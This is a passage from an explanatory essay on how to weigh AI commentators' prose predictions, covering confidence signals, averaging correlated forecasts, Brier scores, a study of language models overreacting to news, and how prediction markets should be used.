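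The way people express confidence can also affect how others judge them after they fail. *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle, Hunsaker and colleagues, 2019) compared confidence expressed in words with confidence expressed through manner. According to The Ladders' *Study reveals the trick to expressing confidence*, people choosing a partner for a task at first preferred candidates who sent confident text messages. After learning that those candidates had performed badly, they ranked them below modest candidates who had performed equally badly. But candidates who had appeared confident on video, speaking loudly and calmly and keeping eye contact, stayed ahead even after people saw their poor results. If the same is true of AI commentators, a failed prediction may damage the reputation of a newsletter writer, whose words readers can quote back, more than that of a podcast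 guest who only seemed sure.

Commentators have reasons to sound more certain than they are. Moore and Bazerman (2023), in *Leadership & overconfidence*, describe how politicians can get into an "arms race" in which each tries to appear more confident than the others. In the updating procedure, confidence should raise the ratio only if the source saves it for claims that are more likely to come true, so it should not raise the ratio for a columnist who writes "will" about everything.

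### Averaging several opinions

When several commentators disagree, a reader could average their estimates instead of choosing between them. Pooling made forecasts more accurate in the 2022 tournament, but it helps less when people make the same mistakes. If n people's estimates are unbiased and equally accurate, and the correlation between any two people's errors is r, the typical error of their average, as a share of one person's, is

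√((1 + (n − 1)r)/n)

Averaging the estimates of five people whose errors are unrelated would reduce the typical error by 55% compared with relying on one person. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five estimates would reduce it by only 23%, and averaging any number could not reduce it by more than 29%. A sixth person who uses different evidence would then help more than twenty more who have read the same articles. In Enke and Zimmermann's experiment, the participants who double-counted went wrong because they averaged messages that all included the same source.

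Averaging is best when people interpret the same evidence differently. If three commentators read the same company announcement and put the chance of a release at 30%, 50% and 70%, their average of 50% is a reasonable answer. When each has separate evidence, an average is too cautious, and multiplying the ratios is better. For example, averaging the conclusions of the two independent reporters would give 50% instead of 80%.

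### What commentary offers besides predictions

Commentary often supplies the questions that forecasters answer. Amodei's remark about 90% of code was a poor forecast, but it led him to list later milestones, and forecasters could turn each of them into a question.

Commentators can also explain how something might happen. A median forecast that AI will assist 18% of work hours doesn't show whether workers will use the time they save to produce more, or what would make the forecast wrong. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the economy mainly because they differed on what very capable AI would do to it, so a good essay on that subject may help a reader more than another forecast of benchmark scores. But a convincing explanation isn't evidence that the predicted event is likely, since Tetlock's hedgehogs had good explanations for most things.

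Finally, journalists and other commentators report facts, which readers can use to adjust the starting probability without deciding how far to trust the writer's predictions. For example, Brooks observed that some demonstrations of household robots took place on film sets.

### Should readers ignore prose predictions?

A stricter policy would be to read commentary for its facts and explanations and ignore its predictions. This saves time and avoids the errors described above, such as counting the same column five times or being won over by its author's confidence.

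Under the assumed numbers in the release example, a reader who ignores both writers and says 20% every month will have an average Brier score of 0.160. If she updates correctly on the reporter, saying 50% after a story and about 11% in months without one, her score improves to 0.132. Updating correctly on the opinion writer improves it only to 0.158. But if the opinion writer persuades her to say 50% whenever he predicts a release, and she says 20% otherwise, her score is 0.193, much worse than if she had ignored him. Ignoring predictions is therefore a good policy for opinion columns if the reader tends to overreact, but it discards useful evidence from reporters.

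An experiment with language models shows a similar pattern. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, tested small models on 500 questions from forecasting platforms, with and without recent news articles. The answer turned out to be yes for 15% of the questions.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.074 |
| Base rate of 15% for every question | 0.127 |
| Small model without news | 0.159 |
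| Same model with news | 0.250 |

News slightly improved the model's ability to rank likely events above unlikely ones, but it also raised the average forecast from 33% to 49%, which hurt the score far more than the better ranking helped. The model seems to have raised its forecast in response to almost any article on the subject. Instructions to consider base rates and discount speculation, along with a limit of five articles, improved the score to 0.184. A second method, making a separate forecast from each article and taking the median, improved it to 0.222. Both methods still scored worse than forecasting without the news.

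This is the best evidence here for ignoring predictions, but it has limits. The models were much weaker than the best current ones, and the articles were general news coverage, not just predictions. The base-rate forecast also had an unfair advantage, since nobody could have known beforehand that exactly 15% of the answers would be yes. Other tests of language models had more mixed results. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that recent news sometimes improved the models' forecasts and sometimes made them worse, partly because the models took rumours too seriously. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025), models often expected human forecasts to change when they didn't, and two of the three models made this mistake more often when they saw the whole series of news updates.

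The main argument against ignoring the news is that the market price scored far better than the base rate, and traders presumably achieved this partly by reading the same kind of coverage. Investors in Ahern and Sosyura's study also benefited from reading takeover rumours, because they could partly distinguish good ones from bad. On the day of publication, share prices rose by nearly 7%, relative to the market, for companies that later received a bid, but by only 3% for those that didn't. Prices then fell by 1.4% on average over the next ten days, so investors had believed the average rumour too much.

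A reasonable compromise is to assign a ratio of 1 to any prediction that contains no new facts and comes from someone with no inside knowledge or track record. This would have made almost no difference for the opinion writer's prediction. The full calculation is worth doing for predictions from people who have sources or a record of scored forecasts, like Cotra's.

### When a published forecast deserves less weight

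The last step is to compare your answer with a published forecast and check whether the forecast came before or after the commentator's claim. If a prediction market gave the model release a 20% chance before the reporter's story, you can start from 20% and multiply the odds by 4, which gives 50%. If the market rose to 45% after the story, traders have probably already taken the story into account, so multiplying those odds by 4 would count it twice and give 77%.

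When an up-to-date forecast with many participants differs from your own answer, you should usually move most of the way towards it, because your ratio was a guess. A forecast with only a few participants deserves less deference, because one person can change the result. If five people say 10%, 15%, 20%, 60% and 70%, the median is 20%, but if the middle person leaves, it jumps to 37.5%. The Metaculus forecast for FrontierMath had this weakness, because it combined only five people's guesses.

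A forecast can also be out of date even if hundreds of experts contributed to it. LEAP's experts, for example, started from an outdated share of work hours. Their forecast also has a different deadline from the columnist's claim about office work, which we restated as a share of at least 10% at the end of 2027. The experts' median is 18% at the end of 2030. A straight line from the mid-2026 share of 6.3% to that median gives just above 10% at the end of 2027, while steady percentage growth gives just under 9%, so the forecast doesn't settle whether the columnist will be right.

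The resolution criteria may also differ from what the reader wants to know. Suppose a market gives a 60% chance that the company will release its model this month, but its rules count a preview for selected customers. A reader who wants to use the model herself has to estimate the chance that a release that meets the rules would be open to her. If she thinks it is 50%, her probability of getting access this month is 30%. This adjustment would be mostly guesswork for the Manifold question about Altman's prediction, because the question's conditions were much stricter than his claim. A reader who wanted to know whether agents had changed what companies produce would learn more from good reporting about those companies than from the market's 10%.
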